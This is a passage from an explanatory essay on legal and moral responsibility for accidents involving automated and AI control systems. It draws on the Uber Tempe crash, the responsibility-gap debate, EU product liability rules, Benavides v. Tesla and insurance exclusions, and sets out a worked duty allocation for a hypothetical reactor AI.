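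The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and plaintiffs and the press blamed the manufacturer and its software. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Elish suspects that blame falls on the operator more readily in the first days after a well-publicised accident. The argument rests on a handful of accidents and their press coverage, so it doesn't show how often operators get the blame, and it concerns public blame more than legal liability. It still suggests that a company should wait for the investigation before naming anyone.

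### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A backup driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The timeline comes from the official accident report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

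| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The driver looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each switch erases the record of her movement |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second, without alerting the driver |
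| About 1 | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The driver starts to steer away |

Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The design relied on the driver to act in that second. Uber also designed the software not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe if full braking could no longer prevent it.

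The car, a Volvo, had factory emergency braking that switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the factory system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber's engineers changed the radar frequency, worked with Volvo on the priority problem and kept the factory braking on.

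The investigators also found other problems that the driver had no control over. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Its self-driving division had no safety department, and the division's head of operations also served as safety manager without a background in safety. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. In the ten months or so before the crash, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of this driver, who had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode.

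But the driver could probably have prevented the death. An attentive person would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react, and the driver spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Phone records showed a television programme streaming throughout. The defence later said it was playing on a personal phone on the passenger seat while the driver looked at a work messaging program on another phone. The investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to counter their complacency as contributing factors. They also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

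Only the driver faced criminal charges. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company in a one-page letter, without giving reasons. Meyer (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family. The driver was charged with negligent homicide and pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) imposed three years of supervised probation and restitution for the victims' economic losses.

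At the hearing, the defence argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving one person alone in the car, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor replied that the driver had "one job and one job only". Both were right about the facts. The driver failed at a task that an attentive person could have done. The company knew some drivers used their phones, but it still gave the task to one person and seldom checked. Elish's term fits only partly, because the driver's own fault was real. It fits the treatment of the company better, because a prosecutor examined the company's choices and never publicly explained why they weren't a crime.

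The accident report doesn't determine legal liability. The NTSB investigates to prevent further accidents and doesn't assign blame, and American law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

### Whether a learning machine leaves nobody responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the opposite worry in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold someone responsible for a machine if that person could predict and control what it does. A machine that learns may behave in ways its maker couldn't predict and its user can't control. Blaming either would then be unfair, so society has to stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

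Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), replies that these machines work under human supervision, so responsibility belongs to the people who set their goals and can stop or update them. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that responsibility comes in several forms, and that people can still demand answers and changes when blame is hard to assign.

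For industrial systems, the critics have the better case. Even if an engineer cannot predict which bad commands a model will send, they can predict that it will send some and decide what safeguards to put between the model and the equipment. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of wrong classifications in Tempe, but Uber could have foreseen the danger. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and it trained its drivers to expect people crossing mid-block, yet its software could not account for that possibility.

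Matthias's argument still has some force when a failure surprises people who tested carefully. Perhaps nobody deserves blame in that case, but someone can still owe compensation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) note in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that some kinds of civil liability require only a fairly simple causal link. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

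Their paper began from the debate about autonomous weapons, but they mean it to cover other systems, such as self-driving cars. They propose two conditions for human control to be meaningful:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** people can trace what the system does back to at least one person in its design or use who understood what it could do and their own responsibility for the results.

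Neither condition requires anyone to watch each decision. A reactor controller with sound limits, set by an engineer who understood them, could meet both while the control room is empty. A system that waits for someone to press a button each time could fail both, as in an example from earlier work on weapons where a person presses a button by reflex when a light comes on.

### A control-room operator with ten seconds to veto

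Suppose the reactor's AI proposes lowering the cooling flow from 50 to 42 litres a minute to save energy. A message appears on the screen, and the change takes effect in ten seconds unless the control-room operator cancels it. The operator would need about seven minutes to examine the proposal properly.

Under the tracking condition, the AI's behaviour should reflect that people care more about an intact reactor than a smaller energy bill. Flow limits and an independent trip can achieve this. The person's veto adds little, because ten seconds is too short to find out that the thermometer behind the AI's proposal is wrong.

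Applying the tracing condition means looking beyond the control-room operator to whoever chose ten seconds and whoever set the flow limits. The condition is met only if one of them understood how the model behaves when a sensor fails. In industry, that knowledge is often split between the supplier's developers, who don't know the reactor, and the company's engineers, who don't know the model. Unless someone combines what they know, both groups can honestly say they didn't understand the risk, which leaves only the operator with the veto to blame.

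Ten seconds can be enough time to intervene, and the driver in Tempe needed far less. Like the crane driver discussed earlier, an attentive driver can see the danger and knows to brake. But attention fades during long quiet periods, so a company that relies on it has to help drivers stay alert. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

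Baum and Laux compare approval to a gate and a veto to a switch. A person who approves a decision has contributed to whatever follows, but the time allowed for a veto can run out when nobody is there to use it. The log should therefore record "no veto" and never "approved", because a lawyer may otherwise present ten seconds of silence as consent.

### Ways to assign responsibility

Companies and lawmakers have several ways to decide who answers for an accident, and most sites will need all of them.

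| Arrangement | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A named senior manager | One person has to explain the limits, staffing and fallback | The name means little without a budget, expertise and the power to say no |
| The operating company's duty for safety | It covers the whole site, whoever built the equipment | The company may know little about the model |
| Supplier liability | It reaches the people who can change the model | Claimants often have to prove a defect, and many business losses don't count |
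| Duties shared by contract | Each task can go to whoever is able to do it | A contract binds only those who sign it, and suppliers cap what they pay |
| Insurance | Money is available quickly | It pays after the harm, and some policies exclude AI |

Naming a manager to decide helps most when departments want different things. Automation World's *Industrial AI's Next Challenge Is Deciding Who Makes The Decision?* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI predicts that a critical machine will fail. Maintenance wants to stop the machine, production has orders to fill, the spare part is three days away, and finance asks which option is cheaper. If the company hasn't chosen someone to decide, the machine keeps running by default, and after it breaks each department can blame another. But naming someone can do little, as at Uber, where the person given the safety manager's duties was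 also in charge of running the tests. After the crash, Uber created a safety department independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars.

The operating company's duty is the hardest to avoid. In 1996 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the conviction of the chemical company Associated Octel after a fire badly burned a contractor's employee who was repairing a tank at its plant. Octel had argued that the contractor controlled how its people worked. The court held that the repair was part of Octel's business, so Octel had to take reasonably practicable steps to make it safe. The same duty would probably apply to a company that runs its reactor with a supplier's AI.

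Contracts can divide the work in more detail, but they also affect who has a reason to do it. Suppose a bad decision would cost the operating company £8 million, the chance of one is 1% a year, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at £200,000. The expected loss is £80,000 a year, of which the supplier bears £2,000. A £50,000 yearly test that removed the risk would be worth doing, but the supplier wouldn't pay for it voluntarily. The company can raise the cap, pay for the test itself, or write the test into the contract. Paying for the test or requiring it in the contract is usually easier to negotiate and prevents the accident, while a higher cap mostly changes who pays for the damage.

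### The EU's new product liability rules

EU countries must bring the revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after that date, so most AI systems already installed stay under the 1985 rules.

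The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the site's own computers or in the cloud. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A court judging whether a product is defective can consider the product's ability to keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer normally has a defence if the defect appeared only after the sale, but not if the cause was an update, or a missing safety update, within the manufacturer's control.

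An operating company can also become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it into use. Moving a setpoint shouldn't count as a substantial modification, but retraining the model on the company's own data might, so the contract should state who may retrain it and who checks the result.

The rules on evidence may matter most for AI, because an injured person rarely has access to the model or the logs. If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court must also presume them if the claimant shows that they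 are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. A supplier that hasn't kept the old model version or its test records will find that difficult, which is another reason to keep decision records.

Suppose the reactor explodes, injures a neighbour and breaks the windows of a nearby house. The neighbour and the householder can claim from the supplier if the AI was defective. The supplier can't reduce what it owes them by showing that the operating company was also at fault, and it can't exclude this liability by contract. It may be able to recover part of the money from the company afterwards.

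The operating company can recover almost nothing under the directive. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, so it covers neither the wrecked reactor nor the lost production. If port software sends a train away empty, the owners of the containers can't claim under it either. Recovering these losses depends on contracts, insurance and ordinary national law, which is why the liability cap in the supplier's contract matters so much.

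The directive also offers little help to someone who blames how the company used a product that wasn't defective, for example by putting one person in charge of too many alarms. Such a claim usually requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### American cases and insurance exclusions

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed for years about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app go ahead, but the case settled before trial.

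*Benavides v. Tesla* is a better guide for physical equipment. In 2019 a driver in Florida using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car drove through a junction and hit two people standing beside a parked vehicle, killing one and badly injuring the other. Tesla blamed the driver, who had been pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 a jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver and one-third on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla contested the verdict.

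The driver was distracted, like the one in Tempe, but a civil jury could divide the fault, and it heard evidence about how the company had designed and marketed the system. Criminal cases have tended to focus on the person at the wheel. After another Autopilot crash, in California, prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter, NHPR reports. One jury's verdict about cars doesn't settle how a court would treat a reactor, where the buyer is a company with its own engineers. But a supplier shouldn't assume that a control-room operator's carelessness would clear it of all liability.

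Insurers have started to limit their cover for AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. It probably wouldn't apply to a reinforcement-learning controller, which generates no text or images, but it could apply to a language-model agent that reschedules cranes. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, covering nearly any use of AI, for policies such as those that protect directors and managers from claims over their decisions. A senior manager who agrees to answer for an AI system should check whether the company's policy has a similar exclusion.

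A company can ask its insurer about specific accidents instead of asking whether the policy "covers AI". For example, it can ask whether the insurer would pay for injuries, damage to the reactor and lost production if a faulty thermometer led the AI to overheat a reactor. Different policies may cover each of these losses, and the company needs the answers in writing. Some insurers, including Munich Re, also sell cover for AI that performs worse than promised, usually after examining the model. That examination may help a buyer who can't assess the model alone.

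### Who should set the limits

Suppliers often say that the customer decides how far to trust the system. Abu-Ghazaleh, whose company supplies AI for ports, told Arab News that "the boundary is theirs to draw" because the operation belongs to the customer. This view makes sense because only the port knows that the crane crew can't return before evening, or that a truck route passes a school. It also suits the supplier, since a customer who sets the limits will find it harder to complain about what the system does within them.

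A company can't set good limits for a model it doesn't understand. Suppose the company lets the AI set the cooling flow anywhere between 40 and 60 litres a minute. The supplier knows that the training data contained almost no cases below 45 at full production, but nobody has asked. The company formally chose the limit, but it didn't have the information that should have determined it.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, similarly argues that to intervene well in a running system, people have to know what they can change and what effect it will have. It also helps to know why the system is going wrong. If a self-parking car heads for the roots of a tree, the driver should know whether a camera is dirty or the software was never able to recognise that kind of ground.

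It is fairer for the supplier to set an outer boundary, based on where it has tested the model, and for the company to choose narrower limits within it. The supplier should disclose the range of its training data, the failures it knows about and what the model does when a sensor is missing or wrong. The company should answer for any choice to go beyond the outer boundary, and the supplier should answer for any known weakness it hid within it. The supplier can't know every site, so it can reasonably refuse a guarantee about a sensor it has never seen, as long as it says that its tests don't cover that sensor.

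The company can also learn about the model by experimenting. Herrmann describes an AI that warns of a failing pump when the pressure fluctuates. Someone at the plant could temporarily raise the warning threshold and check whether the AI would still have given a warning in past cases where a pump failed. An hour of checking might show that the higher threshold is safe, or that it would have missed two failures out of nine.

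Setting the boundary is an ongoing process. Baum and Laux describe the company as repeatedly setting limits, running the system and inspecting the results, all within a longer period in which the supplier remains responsible for design and updates. An update can make the existing limits wrong, so the supplier has to announce it and the company has to review them.

### One bad setpoint change

Suppose the reactor's thermometer has drifted and reads 61°C when the true temperature is 78°C. The AI, in closed-loop mode, lowers the cooling-flow setpoint from 50 to 42 litres a minute, which is within its limits. The temperature climbs, and an alarm on a separate thermometer alerts the control-room operator four minutes before the automatic trip, but restoring the flow would take eight minutes to prevent it. At 105°C the safety system stops the reaction. Nobody gets hurt, but the company loses a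 batch worth £400,000.

The table gives each duty to someone with the authority, information and time to perform it. A real site would replace the job titles with names and add deputies for nights and holidays.

| Duty | Who holds it | Authority | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test how the model responds to a false temperature, and disclose the result | Supplier's lead engineer | Can change the model or restrict its use | Training data and test results | Months before delivery, and before each update |
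| Set the flow limits and require a comparison of the two thermometers | Company's process engineer | Can refuse to connect the AI | Reactor calculations and the supplier's disclosures | Weeks before start-up |
| Approve closed-loop mode, staffing and the fallback | Named senior manager | Controls the budget and can postpone the start | Safety case, drill results and unresolved objections | Weeks before start-up |
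| Keep the thermometer accurate, or withdraw the AI | Maintenance manager | Can withdraw the AI without production's consent | Calibration records | A month between checks |
| Switch the AI off and follow the alarm instruction | Control-room operator | Can act without asking anyone | An independent alarm and a one-page instruction | Must start within one minute, and has four |
| Make sure the automatic trip works | Safety engineer | Can stop production if a test fails | Test records for the sensor, logic and valve | Months between tests |
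| Save the records before anyone restarts the AI | Shift supervisor | Can delay the restart | A written list of what to copy | The first hour after the trip |
| Warn other customers with the same model | Supplier's safety manager | Can advise them to switch the AI off | The company's incident report | A few days |

The control-room operator's duty is to switch the AI off and follow the instruction. They have no duty to prevent the shutdown, because nobody could do that in four minutes. If they wait three minutes, they should explain the delay, but they aren't responsible for the lost batch.

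Different facts would change who is responsible. If the supplier's tests had shown that the model ignores conflicting thermometer readings and the supplier didn't disclose this, the supplier should be held responsible for the loss, and the contract should require it to pay. If the maintenance manager asked for a day to recalibrate the thermometer and the senior manager refused because of a production target, the senior manager should be held responsible. If everyone did their part and the thermometer failed in a way nobody had seen before, perhaps no one deserves blame. The company still bears any loss that its contracts and insurance don't cover, and the process engineer should add the new fault to the tests.

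Before the AI controls the reactor, each person in the table should demonstrate that they can do what their row requires. For example, the maintenance manager might try to withdraw the AI on a busy afternoon. If the production manager has to agree first, the company should either remove that requirement or transfer both the duty and the calibration records to the production manager.
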